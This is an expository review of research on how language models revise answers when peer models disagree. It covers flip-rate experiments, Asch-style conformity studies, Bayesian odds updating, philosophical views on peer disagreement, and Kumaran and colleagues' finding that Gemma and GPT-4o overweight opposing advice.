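# Measuring appropriate and excessive belief revision between language models

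## What a changed answer can and cannot tell us

Large language models increasingly work in groups. One model may check another's draft, or several may answer the same question, read one another's replies and answer again, a setup researchers call multi-agent debate. A model in such a group often drops its own answer for another model's, sometimes because it has learned something from the exchange and sometimes because it is merely going along. Researchers who study belief revision between models try to distinguish these cases and to work out how much one model's answer should influence another model.

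Suppose a model's initial answer to a multiple-choice chemistry question is B. The model then reads the message "I choose (C)" from a peer, meaning another language model, real or simulated, whose answer it sees. When asked again, the model answers C. Any change from the initial answer is a flip, and a flip to a peer's answer is an adoption.

Several different processes would produce that same record. The model may have treated the peer's answer as evidence, as when two friends add up a restaurant bill, get different totals, and conclude that one of them made a mistake. A rationale might also have persuaded the model, but this peer gave only an answer. The model may instead give way to any disagreement, regardless of who disagrees or what the question is. Or the peer may have had no effect, and the model would have moved to C if someone had simply asked it twice.

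A model may change its answer even when it hasn't been told what other models said. In *Not All Flips Are Conformity*, Hao, Wu and colleagues (2026) gave exam questions to five copies of OpenAI's GPT-4o and kept the questions on which the copies disagreed. They then asked each copy to reconsider without telling it what the others had said, and 37% of the answers changed. The title of *Most LLM Conformity Needs No Speaker* (2026) makes the related claim that most of the effect measured in tests of peer pressure does not depend on anyone speaking.

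### The two-turn experiment

Nearly all the studies build on the same procedure. The researcher asks a model a question, records its answer, shows it one or more peer answers, and asks again. Qu, Fu and Hu (2026), in *Easier to Mislead Than to Correct*, ran a typical version on four small open-weight models (models whose parameters anyone can download) with 2,500 multiple-choice questions. In the first round, the model answers and rates its confidence from 1 to 10. In the second, it reads six short lines such as "I am leaning toward (D)", each under a different first name, and answers again. The question and its first answer remain in the conversation.

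The researchers write those six lines themselves instead of collecting them from other models, so they can decide whether the peers agree, whether they are right, and whether one of them has the title of team leader. This control makes the test somewhat less realistic, since six peers who all pick the same wrong option may be rare in practice. Hao and colleagues instead showed each copy of GPT-4o the other four copies' actual answers.

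Some designs collect the model's initial answer in a separate conversation, so the model doesn't see that answer when it responds again. In *Do as We Do, Not as You Think*, Weng, Chen and Wang (2025) asked each question in one run with the model alone and in another where six peers answered before it. A "flip" in this design is a difference between the two runs, which is slightly different from a model reversing an answer it gave earlier in the same conversation.

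Flips can be sorted into three kinds when there is an answer key. A harmful flip goes from the correct answer to a wrong one, a beneficial flip goes from a wrong answer to the correct one, and a flip between two wrong answers does not affect the score. Hao and colleagues counted 960 cases in which a copy of GPT-4o kept its answer when asked to reconsider alone but adopted a peer's answer after seeing the peers' choices. Of these flips, 295 were harmful, 349 were beneficial, and 316 went from wrong to wrong. The flip rate, which is the share of cases with any flip, combines all three kinds.

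Rates in the two directions also have different denominators, because only an initially correct answer can undergo a harmful flip and only an initially wrong one can undergo a beneficial flip. If a model first answers 70 of 100 questions correctly and wrong peers lead it to abandon 14 of those answers, its harmful flip rate is 20%. If correct peers lead it to fix 12 of the other 30, its beneficial flip rate is 40%. The beneficial rate is twice the harmful rate, yet the model ends with two fewer correct answers than it started with. *Conformity Mitigations in Large Language Models Lie on a Single Resistance-Receptivity Frontier* (2026) defines resistance as the share of initially correct answers that the model keeps when peers give a wrong one, which is 80% in this example. It defines receptivity as the share of initially wrong answers that the model replaces with the correct one when peers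 give it, which is 40% here.

Researchers use the word "conformity" for several of these quantities. In most of their tests, Weng and colleagues define the "conformity rate" as the share of initially correct answers that the model gets wrong once peers are present. For GPT-4o facing six wrong peers, it was 24.4%. Hao and colleagues use "strict conformity" for any case in which a model whose answer had stayed the same without peers adopts a peer's answer, even if the change corrects a mistake. A model can conform in either sense without being unreasonable. In the narrower sense that matters for judging a model, conformity is movement toward a peer's answer beyond what the evidence in the peer's message warrants. To measure this, researchers need to establish how much movement the evidence warrants, which requires probabilities as well as answers.

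### Beliefs behind the answers

If the model gives B a probability of 70% before it hears from anyone, 70% is its prior. If the peer's message lowers that probability to 40%, 40% is its posterior. Odds express a probability as a ratio of for to against, so 70% corresponds to odds of 7 to 3, and 40% to odds of 2 to 3. Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability given new evidence, is easiest to apply in odds. Confidence is calibrated when it matches accuracy, so about 70 of every 100 answers that a calibrated model gives with 70% confidence are right.

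Flips are a coarse measure of belief change. Suppose that B and C are the only serious candidates and that the model always gives the likelier one. The model still answers B if B's probability falls from 70% to 52%, but a much smaller fall, from 51% to 49%, flips its answer to C. A model that flips often may therefore be overreacting to its peers, or it may have been close to undecided on many questions and made small, appropriate revisions.

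The probabilities are also hard to obtain. Qu and colleagues asked the models to rate their own confidence, but chose not to treat the ratings as calibrated probabilities. Hao and colleagues derived confidence from the probabilities that the model assigns to its own output words. Both methods only estimate a model's prior, and the estimate can be wrong.

### Asch's line experiments and two kinds of influence

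Social psychologists had the same difficulty with people. In early experiments on suggestion, they asked students for their opinions or preferences, later told them what experts or large groups of their peers thought, and asked again. Many students changed their answers. In *Opinions and Social Pressure*, Asch (1955) wondered whether anyone had really changed an opinion or whether the successes were "scored only on paper" because students gave the answers they thought a good subject should give. The two-turn experiment on language models has nearly the same form, so his doubt applies to it too.

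Asch's experiments, which he began publishing in 1951, used a question with an obvious answer. A student sat among seven to nine others and said aloud which of three lines matched a fourth in length. The others were working for Asch, and on 12 of the 18 trials they all gave the same wrong answer before the student's turn came. *Studies of Independence and Conformity* (Asch, 1956) reports that 123 students erred on 36.8% of those trials, compared with 0.7% for students who judged the lines without a group. Most answers were still correct, and 24% of the students never went along with the group, though textbook retellings tend to stress the yielding.

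The interviews afterwards are the most relevant to language models, because students who had given the same wrong answers explained them very differently. Some had concluded that so many people must be right and that their own eyes were wrong. Others saw the lines correctly throughout but went along because they could not bear to stand out. A few seemed unaware that they had yielded. Asch also ran a version in which the student wrote the answers while the others still spoke theirs. Errors fell to 12.5%, though only 14 students took part.

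*LLMs Trust Their Own* (2026) reports a test of Asch's design on twelve models. When facing a unanimous majority, the models conformed in 13.3% of cases if they answered directly and 6.7% if they reasoned step by step first, compared with 32% for humans. We can't tell from these rates which of Asch's students, if any, the yielding models resemble.

*A Study of Normative and Informational Social Influences upon Individual Judgment* (Deutsch and Gerard, 1955) is the source of the standard terms for the difference. Informational influence means accepting what others say as evidence about reality. Normative influence means conforming to what others expect. Deutsch and Gerard use a measuring instrument to illustrate information without social pressure. Someone who judges one line to be longer, then learns that a trusted instrument gives a different result, may well change the answer, and social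 pressure is very unlikely to be the reason. Deutsch and Gerard also note that the two kinds of influence commonly occur together.

To separate normative from informational influence, Deutsch and Gerard varied the social setting of Asch's task and kept the wrong answers the same. Students who sat face to face made an average of 7.08 errors in the direction of the group. Students who sat behind partitions and answered by pressing a button made 5.92. When the experimenters kept the partitions but promised theatre tickets to the most accurate groups, errors rose to 12.47. Deutsch and Gerard attributed these differences to normative influence. Students behind partitions still made more errors than people make alone, which Deutsch and Gerard took as a sign that the students also used one another as a source of information. The differences do not fully establish the motive, because a prize for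 accuracy also gives a student some reason to think that the others are trying harder, which would make their answers better evidence.

In the same study, some students behind the partitions wrote down their own judgment before they learned what the others had chosen. They averaged 1.37 errors, compared with 5.92 for students who had written nothing. This result is relevant to designing tests for models because the model's first answer stays in view in the experiment of Qu and colleagues but not in the wrong-peer test of Weng and colleagues. Models may not respond to commitment as people do, but it would be rash to compare the two studies' rates as if the designs were the same.

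### Why the test has to compare conditions

Asch could interview his students, though they underestimated how often they had yielded. A researcher can ask a model why it switched, but the reply is more generated text and may not describe what caused the switch. It is also unclear what wanting to fit in would mean for a language model. Researchers can instead test whether the model's behaviour changes with features of the situation that carry no information about the right answer, such as an audience or the prospect of evaluation. *Large Language Models Exhibit Normative Conformity* (2026) takes this approach to Deutsch and Gerard's distinction, and points out that earlier studies that count flips rarely manipulate such features and so do not necessarily identify the mechanism. Hao and colleagues are similarly cautious and describe their categories as patterns of response.

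Comparisons can still support or rule out explanations, because the explanations predict different things. A model that treats peers as evidence should switch more readily for a peer that is right nine times in ten than for one that guesses, and less readily when it was nearly certain of its original answer. If reasons persuade the model, a good rationale should shift its answer more than an empty one. If it yields to disagreement itself, the peer's record and argument should make little difference. If it would have changed its answer anyway, the changes will also appear in a no-peer control, where the researcher asks again under the same conditions but without a peer message.

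Such comparisons yield a rate over many questions. They cannot show which process caused a particular switch from B to C, because no single run tests the model both with and without the peer's message, and more than one process may contribute to the same answer.

In tests by Qu and colleagues, Qwen2.5-7B abandoned 95.5% of its initially correct answers when all six peers gave the same wrong answer, and it corrected 98.2% of its mistakes when all six were right. Its final answer was in effect the peers' answer, so it was almost useless as a check on them. Gemma-2-9B abandoned only 18.4% of its correct answers when the peers were all wrong, but it corrected just 5.0% of its mistakes when they were all right, so its peers could do little to help it.

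Models that always defer to their peers and models that never do are both of little use for reviewing one another's work. *Conformity Mitigations in Large Language Models Lie on a Single Resistance-Receptivity Frontier* warns that one miscalibrated model can pull a whole group off a correct answer. It also explains why telling models to stand firm is a poor remedy. A model that has only its own answer and its peers' answers can give its own more weight, but it then rejects correct peers along with incorrect ones. A group needs models that change their answers when the evidence is good, and only then.

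Probability theory gives a standard for how much a model should revise its beliefs, and researchers test models against it by telling them how reliable a peer is or by checking whether the models' stated beliefs are consistent with each other. Other experiments repeat the question with no peer present, vary a peer's argument while keeping its answer fixed, or compare harmful changes of answer with beneficial ones. A last group looks beyond models' public answers to their private answers, their confidence and what they write while reasoning.

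## How far a rational agent should move when a peer disagrees

A question has two options, B and C, one of which is correct. An agent gives B a probability of p, so its odds on B are p/(1−p). A peer then answers C without giving reasons (a bare answer). The agent knows the peer's reliability, q, the probability that the peer picks the correct option. For simplicity, q is the same whether B or C is correct, and the peer's mistakes are unrelated to the agent's reasons for believing B.

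Bayes' rule multiplies the agent's odds by a likelihood ratio. This ratio compares how probable the peer's message would be if B were correct with how probable it would be if C were correct. If B is correct, the peer answers C only by making a mistake, which has a probability of 1−q. If C is correct, the peer answers C by getting the question right, which has a probability of q. The agent's new odds on B are therefore

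p/(1−p) × (1−q)/q.

An agent that wants to be right as often as possible gives the likelier answer, so it should switch to C when these odds fall below 1, which happens when p(1−q) < (1−p)q. Adding pq to both sides reduces this to p < q. The agent should therefore switch exactly when the peer's reliability, q, exceeds the agent's confidence, p.

Suppose the agent is 80% confident in B, and a peer that is right 70% of the time answers C. The peer's answer multiplies the agent's odds on B by 3/7, from 4 to 12/7. That is a probability of about 63%, so the agent should keep B but with less confidence. If the agent had started at 60%, its odds would have fallen from 3/2 to 9/14, or about 39%, and it should have switched to C.

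It can therefore be fully rational for an agent to switch to a peer's answer without seeing an argument for it. The agent that started at 60% should switch to C because it should now consider B probably wrong. An agent can also make a mistake without changing its answer. If it starts at 80% and stays there, it has ignored evidence, even though it should still answer B.

Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025), in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change*, use this calculation as an ideal observer against which to compare a model's final confidence. A model over-updates if it moves further than the ideal observer and under-updates if it moves less. In the first example, a model that dropped from 80% to 52% would over-update without flipping its answer.

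### Several peers

Each additional peer that answers C multiplies the odds by its own likelihood ratio, provided that the peers err independently. Errors are independent if, for a given correct answer, one peer's mistake does not make another's more likely. An agent that is 90% confident in B has odds of 9 on B. Two independent peers with 70% reliability who answer C reduce its confidence to 62%, so it should keep B. A third reduces its confidence to about 41%, so it should switch to C.

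With four options, two peers that answer C are enough to make C more likely than B. Suppose the agent spreads its remaining 10% evenly over the other three options, and a mistaken peer is equally likely to pick any wrong one. The agent's odds on B against C are then 27 to 1. A peer answers C 70% of the time if C is correct but only 10% of the time if B is correct, so each peer that answers C divides the odds by 7. One peer leaves them at 27/7, the same as with two options, and a second brings them to 27/49. Peers that err independently rarely pick the same wrong option when there are three, so their agreement is stronger evidence that they are right than it is with two options.

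The table shows the agent's final confidence in B when it starts at 90% and every peer is 70% reliable.

| Peers answering C | Two options, independent peers | Four options, independent peers | Two options, copied peers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 79% | 75% | 79% |
| 2 | 62% | 35% | 79% |
| 3 | 41% | 7% | 79% |

The last column assumes that the peers are copies of one model and make identical mistakes. Once the agent has seen one copy's answer, it can predict the others, so they add no evidence. Three copies therefore count as one peer, and the agent should stay with B, although three independent peers would have given it good reason to switch. A researcher who knows only how the peers voted cannot tell whether the agent should have switched.

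Peers can also share mistakes without being copies, for example when a question has a tempting wrong option. Suppose that in the four-option case C is so tempting that, whenever C is wrong, every mistaken peer chooses it. If two peers answer C, the agent's confidence in its own answer should then be 78% instead of 35%.

Easwaran, Fenton-Glynn and colleagues (2016) suggest in *Updating on the Credences of Others* that each partly dependent peer get a weight below 1, applied as an exponent to that peer's odds. If five peers are worth only three independent ones, each gets a weight of 3/5. On a two-option question, five such peers would move the agent from 90% to 41%, while five fully independent ones would move it to about 12%. They leave open whether any simple formula can handle dependence in general.

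Discussion can itself make peers' opinions dependent on one another. In an example from the same paper, three people give a proposition probabilities of 80%, 60% and 60%. If their opinions are independent, the first person should move to 90% after hearing the other two. But suppose the other two talk first and each rises to 69%. If the first person still treats their opinions as independent, they will move to 95%, because they count each of the other two's original opinions twice. A model in a later round of debate faces the same problem, since the answers it reads may already reflect one another.

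When equally reliable, independent peers disagree on a two-option question, opposing votes cancel, so only the margin matters. Easwaran and colleagues point out that if each juror is 80% reliable, a vote of 10 to 0 is exactly as strong evidence as a vote of 1,010 to 1,000, though many people would expect the unanimous vote to be stronger.

These calculations affect how to read the flip rates reported by Qu and colleagues, who showed models six peers giving the same answer. If a model took the six to be independent and 70% reliable, its confidence in its own answer should fall from 90% to about 5%, even on a two-option question. If it took them to be copies of one another, its confidence should fall only to 79%. Qwen2.5-7B's near-total deference to its peers therefore does not prove that it updated irrationally, since that depends on what it had reason to assume about them.

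### Equal weight and total evidence

The discussion so far has taken the agent's own confidence as given. Philosophers disagree about how much someone may keep relying on their own reasoning after an equally capable judge of the same evidence reaches the opposite conclusion. They call such a judge an epistemic peer, which is a stricter term than "peer" when it means any other language model.

*Epistemology of Disagreement* (Christensen, 2007) describes two friends with equally good records at splitting restaurant bills in their heads. On one bill, the first calculates that each person owes $43, and the second calculates $45. Christensen argues that each friend should now consider the two figures about equally likely. To decide who made the mistake, they need grounds that are independent of the disputed reasoning, so the first friend cannot argue that the second must be wrong because the share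 is $43.

If the second friend had announced a share of $450, which is more than the whole bill, the first friend could reasonably dismiss it. Christensen explains that checking a share against the total is far more reliable than mental arithmetic, and that the second friend has probably not done this check. Confidence alone would not be enough to justify dismissing the other answer. Christensen imagines someone who adds up the numbers on a friend's ticket in a million-ticket lottery and becomes almost certain that it lost. The friend then adds the same numbers and announces a win. The first person should now seriously doubt that the ticket lost. The odds rule gives the same result, because a winning ticket is very improbable, but so is an adding mistake that happens to produce the winning number.

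*Reflection and Disagreement* (Elga, 2007) defends the equal weight view, which holds that an epistemic peer's conclusion deserves as much weight as one's own. Elga imagines two friends who judge a long series of horse races but never learn the results. If one friend could reasonably be 70% confident of being right whenever they disagreed, then after enough disagreements that friend could conclude that the other had made most of the mistakes and was the worse judge. Elga finds this absurd because comparing their verdicts gives no evidence about who was more accurate.

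Elga's general principle also covers people who are not equally reliable. After a disagreement, the probability an agent assigns to being right should equal the probability it would have assigned beforehand to being right if such a disagreement arose. With two options and independent errors, this is the odds rule again. If the agent is right with probability p and the peer with probability q, they disagree when exactly one of them is right. The agent alone is right with probability p(1−q), and the peer alone with probability (1−p)q. Elga allows the prior assessment to include how confident each party was, so a calibrated confidence can serve as p. Elga accepts that the judgement of 99 independent epistemic peers should far outweigh the agent's own.

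In *Peer Disagreement and Higher Order Evidence*, Kelly (2011) objects that the equal weight view neglects the original evidence. Suppose two people study the same evidence for a hypothesis. One gives it a probability of 20%, which the evidence supports, and the other misjudges the evidence and gives it 80%. On the equal weight view, both should move to 50%. Kelly agrees that the person who judged correctly may have to move somewhat, but finds it implausible that both should move equally far. In another of Kelly's cases, the evidence supports 30%, but two people have reached 70% and 90%. If they split the difference, their new belief of 80% is reasonable on the equal weight view, even though both misjudged the evidence.

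Kelly's alternative is the total evidence view, on which a reasonable belief depends on both the original evidence and what each person concluded from it. Kelly grants that if someone knows nothing relevant except other people's opinions, those opinions settle what it is reasonable to believe. The disagreement is about people who also have the original evidence. Kelly holds that what they can reasonably believe depends partly on whether they judged that evidence correctly. Elga replies that this doesn't help someone who has no independent way of knowing which of the two people judged it correctly.

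Neither side has won general acceptance. In *Disagreements, Philosophical and Otherwise*, Weatherson (2013) raises the problem that philosophers disagree about the equal weight view itself, so anyone who holds it seems bound to become less confident in it. According to *More hope for conciliationism*, views that require people to move substantially toward their epistemic peers have received mostly negative attention since the early debate.

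Kelly's objection shows a limit of using the ideal observer to test language models. The calculation starts from the model's initial confidence, whether or not the question supports it, so a model that is 80% confident for bad reasons can apply the odds rule perfectly and still end up with an unreasonable belief. A researcher who knows only the model's initial confidence and the peer's reliability may also mistake a justified revision for over-updating. The model can still see the question when it reads the peer's answer, so the disagreement may lead it to check its work, find a real mistake, and move much further than the peer's reliability alone would justify.

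### When agreement should raise confidence

People often take equal weight to mean averaging. Two people at 80% and 20% would meet at 50%, and two people both at 80% would stay there. Easwaran and colleagues argue that averaging goes wrong when the two people already agree or nearly agree. They borrow an example from Christensen in which a doctor is 97% confident in a drug dosage and an equally qualified colleague independently arrives at 96%. Averaging would slightly lower the first doctor's confidence, even though the colleague has confirmed the dosage.

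Their own rule, which they call Upco, multiplies odds. If one person gives an option a credence (a degree of belief) of p and the other gives the same option a credence of r, both should move to

pr / (pr + (1−p)(1−r)).

For the doctors, this rule gives about 99.8%, which is higher than either doctor's starting credence. Easwaran and colleagues call this effect synergy. When two people start at 80% and 20%, the same rule moves both to 50%, as averaging would. Easwaran and colleagues suggest that philosophers came to equate equal weight with averaging because so many of their examples are symmetric in this way.

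Multiplying also makes the order of the messages irrelevant. Suppose a person at 30% meets one peer at 50% and another at 80%. Averaging with each in turn gives 60% if the peer at 50% comes first, but 52.5% if the peer at 80% comes first. Upco gives 63% either way. This matters for a model that reads several peers in sequence, because the order of equally informative messages should not affect its final probability.

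Upco has the same form as the odds rule. On a two-option question, a peer that gives C a probability of 70% gives B 30%, so under Upco the agent multiplies its odds on B by 3/7. But Easwaran and colleagues caution that a person's degree of belief is not, in general, the same as their reliability. If a peer claims to be 99% sure but is right only 70% of the time when it does so, the agent should use 70%.

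Synergy also depends on the parties having separate evidence. *Updating on the Credences of Others* gives the example of three people in Southern California who each put the chance of a sunny Saturday at 80%, only because they know that 80% of days there are sunny. Multiplying their odds would give more than 98%, but they have nothing to learn from one another and should stay at 80%. *Updating on the evidence of others* (2024) helps explain why. For opinions about objective chances, Upco in effect adds the other person's evidence to one's own, so it would count shared evidence twice.

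Flip rates don't measure how a model responds to agreement, because a peer that gives the same answer offers no alternative to switch to. The model can still under-update if its confidence doesn't rise after an independent peer agrees, or over-update if its confidence rises sharply after a copy of itself agrees.

### Aumann's theorem and common priors

In *Agreeing to Disagree* (1976), the game theorist Robert Aumann proved a theorem about when rational agents must agree. Two agents start with the same prior probabilities, receive different private information and update by Bayes' rule. Each knows what kinds of information the other might have received, but not what the other actually learned. If their posterior probabilities for an event are common knowledge, the two posteriors must be equal. The theorem applies only when the posteriors are common knowledge, which is a demanding condition.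 Both agents must know both posteriors, know that the other knows them, know that the other knows that they know, and so on without end.

The proof starts from the set of situations that remain possible given what is common knowledge. The first agent's posterior is x in all of them, since otherwise its value would not be common knowledge. The prior probability of the event, given that one of these situations holds, is an average of the first agent's posteriors across them, so it is also x. By the same reasoning, it equals the second agent's posterior, y. Because the agents share a prior, this probability is the same for both, so x equals y.

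The theorem does not guarantee that the shared probability is accurate or require two agents to agree after a single exchange. In 1982 the economists John Geanakoplos and Heraklis Polemarchakis showed that, with finitely many possible pieces of information, such agents reach agreement if they keep announcing their revised probabilities, since each announcement reveals a little more of what the speaker knows.

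Without a common prior, the last step of the proof fails. Suppose one agent gives B a probability of 80%, another gives it 30%, and neither has any private information. Learning each other's figures, and knowing that both know them, gives neither agent a reason to change its own, so they can keep disagreeing without breaking Bayes' rule.

Two language models may not share a prior, since their training data and methods may differ, and their stated probabilities may not even be consistent. The theorem therefore doesn't justify requiring them to converge or treating continued disagreement as a failure. Copies of a single model come closest to sharing a prior, but if they all read the same question, they have no private information to exchange, and their agreement adds little evidence about the answer.

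An agent should still take a peer's answer into account when the two don't share a prior. The odds rule uses only the agent's own confidence and its own estimate of the peer's reliability, so an answer from a peer that is right 70% of the time should shift the agent's odds by the same amount whether or not their priors match.

### Why rational updates average out

Bayes' rule also limits what an agent can expect of its own future beliefs. If it expected to be less confident tomorrow, on average, it would already have reason to be less confident today. This constraint is called the martingale property. *Martingale Score* (He, Shirado and colleagues, 2025) states it as an expected change in belief of zero, given the prior, and bases a test of language models on it.

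The earlier example can serve as a check. An agent is 80% confident in B, and a peer that is 70% reliable is about to answer. The agent should expect the peer to answer B with probability 0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.3, which is 62%, and to answer C with probability 38%. If the peer answers B, the agent's confidence rises to 90.3%. If it answers C, the agent's confidence falls to 63.2%. The average of the two results, weighted by their probabilities, is 80%, the agent's starting confidence.

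This agent can predict that its confidence is more likely to rise than to fall. Its expected change is still zero, because the fall would be larger by enough to offset its lower probability. The common informal statement of the property, that a rational agent cannot predict the direction of its next update, is therefore not strictly correct.

The balance holds over all the messages the agent might receive, in the proportions it expects. If an experiment shows a rational model only dissenting peers, the model's confidence will fall on average without violating this property. Poor calibration can also upset the balance. If the agent in the example is right only 60% of the time when it reports 80% confidence, the peer will disagree more often than the agent expects. The agent's average confidence will then drop from 80% to about 78%, even though it updates correctly on every message. A drift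 across many questions shows that something is wrong, but the error may be in the prior rather than in the response to peers.

Elga discusses a related principle, that people should trust their own future opinions as they would an expert's, and notes that it fails when they expect to forget something or think less clearly. Someone who expects to be drunk at midnight and confident that they can drive has no reason to share that confidence now. Similarly, a model that could predict it would give in to repeated disagreement should not lower its confidence in advance.

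### What the rule leaves open

The odds rule needs a value for the peer's reliability, and probability theory does not supply one. Elga sets aside the question of how to judge reliability as vast and specific to each subject, since judging a weather forecaster is quite different from judging a dentist. Even a good track record can mislead, because a peer that is right 70% of the time overall might be right 90% of the time on easy questions and 50% on hard ones. Its answer to a hard question with two options would then give no evidence about which is correct, and disagreements are most likely on hard questions.

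Dependence is just as difficult to determine. Two models trained on much the same text may share mistakes even if different companies built them. How often they share mistakes can vary by subject, so their agreement might be strong evidence that an arithmetic answer is correct but weak evidence that an obscure historical date is.

When a peer gives a rationale, the likelihood ratio should cover the whole message, not just the answer. Suppose a peer with 70% reliability has reduced the agent's confidence in B from 90% to 79%, and then adds an argument. If the peer would be five times as likely to produce that argument when C is correct as when B is correct, the agent's confidence in B should fall to about 44% and it should switch to C. If the peer could argue equally well for either answer, the agent's confidence should stay at 79%. An agent that can check the argument may need to rely on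 the peer much less, because a valid proof is good evidence whoever wrote it. If the agent can't check it, the value of the rationale depends on how often peers write equally convincing ones for wrong answers.

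## Experiments that tell the model how reliable its peer is

The odds rule takes the peer's reliability as an input, which a researcher can state in the prompt. If the researcher has also measured the model's confidence beforehand, the rule gives exactly what that confidence should be afterwards. Kumaran and colleagues, most of them at Google DeepMind, ran this experiment on five models and reported it in a July 2025 preprint, before the journal version.

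### Advice from a peer of stated accuracy

Each question asked for a city's latitude and gave two options, such as 16.8 and 25.3 for Ban Pa Sak. The wrong option was always about 50% above or below the correct one. Gemma 3 12B, a small open-weight model from Google, got about three-quarters of such questions right.

In a second prompt, the researchers then told Gemma about another language model trained on the same dataset. They gave this peer's accuracy, explained that an accuracy of 70%, for example, meant a 70% chance that its answer was correct, and reported its bare answer. Gemma could then change its own answer. The researchers had made up the peer, including its accuracy and its answer.

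The second prompt varied in three ways. The peer's answer matched Gemma's first answer, contradicted it or was blank. The peer's stated accuracy ranged from 50% to 100% in steps of ten points. The prompt either showed Gemma's first answer or replaced it with "xx". Gemma answered each of 2,000 questions once under each of the 36 combinations.

If the prompt omits a language model's first answer, the model has no record of it. The researchers could therefore measure Gemma's confidence in an answer, then hide that answer and test how Gemma responded to a peer. This would not work with people, because they remember what they said.

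The researchers measured Gemma's confidence by the probabilities it assigned to "a" and "b" as the next token in its reply. These probabilities were too extreme, so they flattened them with a single scaling factor, chosen on 40,000 other questions to match confidence to accuracy as closely as possible. After scaling, confidence still differed from accuracy by an average of 9 percentage points. They then compared Gemma's final confidence in its first choice with the ideal observer's, whether or not Gemma had kept that choice.

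| Peer's answer | Gemma's first answer | Flip rate | Final confidence compared with the ideal observer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blank | Hidden | about 12% | 0.00 |
| Blank | Shown | 0% | +0.21 |
| Same | Hidden | near 0% | +0.05 |
| Same | Shown | 0% | +0.09 |
| Opposite | Hidden | 85.0% | −0.30 |
| Opposite | Shown | 39.2% | +0.09 |

The preprint reports an average flip rate of 32.5% across the three hidden conditions, which implies a rate of about 12% when the peer's answer was blank. In that blank condition, Gemma's final confidence was almost exactly right on average, so asking again did not distort it. When the first answer was hidden and a peer disagreed, Gemma's final confidence in its first choice was 30 points too low.

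### How much an opposing answer counted

Gemma used the stated accuracies, flipping more often when the prompt described the opposing peer as more accurate. But it kept flipping at confidence levels where it should have stopped.

Under the odds rule, a peer should never flip an answer that the agent holds with confidence greater than the peer's accuracy. Kumaran and colleagues tested peer accuracies of 50%, 60% and 70% on 10,000 questions each, with the first answer hidden. Gemma's flip rate fell below half only once its initial confidence reached 77%, 92% and 96%, respectively.

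The first of these figures is the most striking, because a peer that is right half the time on a two-option question provides no information, so its answer should not change the model's. Random variation cannot explain the result. The model sampled its answers in proportion to its raw probabilities, so it sometimes changed its answer without any change in belief. But a calibrated confidence of 77% corresponds to a raw probability of about 98%, so sampling alone would reverse such an answer only about one time in fifty.

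The thresholds also indicate how much weight the peer's answer received, because at the threshold it just offsets the starting odds. A confidence of 77% means odds of about 3.3, so an opposing answer from a peer with 50% accuracy divided Gemma's odds by about 3.3 when it should have left them unchanged. An opposing answer from a peer with 60% accuracy should have divided the odds by 1.5, but it divided them by about 11.5. With a peer of 70% accuracy, it should have divided them by 2.3, but it divided them by about 24.

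Kumaran and colleagues also stress how abruptly Gemma went from nearly always switching to rarely switching as its confidence rose. The problem is that Gemma's thresholds were at the wrong confidence levels, not that they were sharp, since the odds rule also has a sharp threshold.

A second measure, the overweighting ratio, is the observed change in confidence divided by the change the ideal observer would make. With the first answer hidden, the ratio averaged 2.58 for opposing answers and 1.095 for supporting ones. In the earlier example, disagreement from a peer with 70% reliability should lower an agent's confidence from 80% to 63%. If the fall were 2.58 times as large, confidence would drop to 37% and the agent would change its answer.

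The confidence scale may explain part of the gap between the two ratios. An agent that is 80% confident can rise by at most 20 points but can fall by 80. If a 70% reliable peer agrees, the ideal rise is about 10 points, so even a jump to complete certainty gives a ratio of about 2. If the peer disagrees, a fall to zero gives a ratio of nearly 5. The ratio is also undefined for a peer that is right half the time, because the ideal change is zero. The thresholds have neither problem, so they are better evidence that Gemma over-updated.

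A model might reasonably doubt the accuracy stated in a prompt, particularly when the peer is invented, but suspecting that a peer is less accurate than stated would make the peer less influential. If Gemma suspected that a peer with a stated accuracy of 70% was little better than chance, its threshold should have been below 70%, but it was 96%. To justify its thresholds, Gemma would have had to believe that the peers were far more accurate than the prompt stated, and that the coin toss was right 77% of the time.

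The prompt also said that the peer had trained on the same dataset, which makes shared mistakes likely. This does not justify the thresholds either, because when two parties disagree on a two-option question, the one more likely to be right overall is still more likely to be right, however many mistakes they share. Errors in measuring confidence are a more serious concern, but Gemma's thresholds were 26 to 32 points too high, while the average calibration gap was 9 points. The gap could be larger at particular levels of confidence.

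### How one model can be both stubborn and too easily moved

Gemma also stuck too firmly to its first answer when that answer was visible. When the peer's answer was left blank, showing Gemma its first answer stopped it from ever changing that answer and left it 21 points overconfident. Seeing the answer gave Gemma no new evidence, since it had produced that answer itself from the same question. Kumaran and colleagues call this choice-supportive bias, psychologists' term for people's tendency to think better of an option once they have chosen it.

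In the most common kind of test, the model's first answer stays in view and a peer disagrees. Seeing its own answer makes the model too confident, and the opposing answer then lowers its confidence too much, so the two errors partly offset each other. For Gemma 3 12B, the resulting confidence was only 9 points above the ideal. When Kumaran and colleagues subtracted the boost caused by the visible answer, they found that opposing answers still had twice the effect they should have had.

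The larger Gemma 3 27B's confidence was on average within one point of the ideal when its first answer was visible and the peer disagreed. But it was 34 points underconfident when its first answer was hidden and the peer disagreed, and 14 points overconfident when its first answer was visible and the peer's was blank. A researcher who had run only the first condition might therefore have concluded that the model weighed disagreement almost perfectly.

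The other models differed in the balance between the two errors. The table gives flip rates when the peer disagreed and overweighting ratios when the first answer was hidden.

| Model | Flips, first answer hidden | Flips, first answer shown | Ratio, opposing answers | Ratio, supporting answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 85.0% | 39.2% | 2.58 | 1.095 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 73.8% | 39.2% | 3.40 | 1.26 |
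| GPT-4o | 87.9% | 83.8% | 2.44 | 1.08 |
| o1-preview | 81.8% | 36.2% | not available | not available |

GPT-4o and o1-preview, both from OpenAI, answered harder questions in which the two latitudes were closer together. Showing GPT-4o its first answer did little to reduce flips after opposing advice, although it cut flips from 35.2% to 0.7% when the peer's answer was blank. GPT-4o was already 15 points underconfident with no advice and its first answer hidden, so about half of its 31-point underconfidence after opposing advice may have had nothing to do with the peer. OpenAI does not provide o1-preview's output probabilities, so only flip rates are available for that model, from 150 questions per condition.

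The fifth model, DeepSeek 7B, changed its answer more often when the peer agreed (47.2%) than when it disagreed (33.7%), and the peer's stated accuracy made no significant difference. The model apparently could not use the advice at all. Its lower flip rate after disagreement therefore doesn't indicate good judgement, and ranking it with the other four by how well it resisted the peer would be a mistake.

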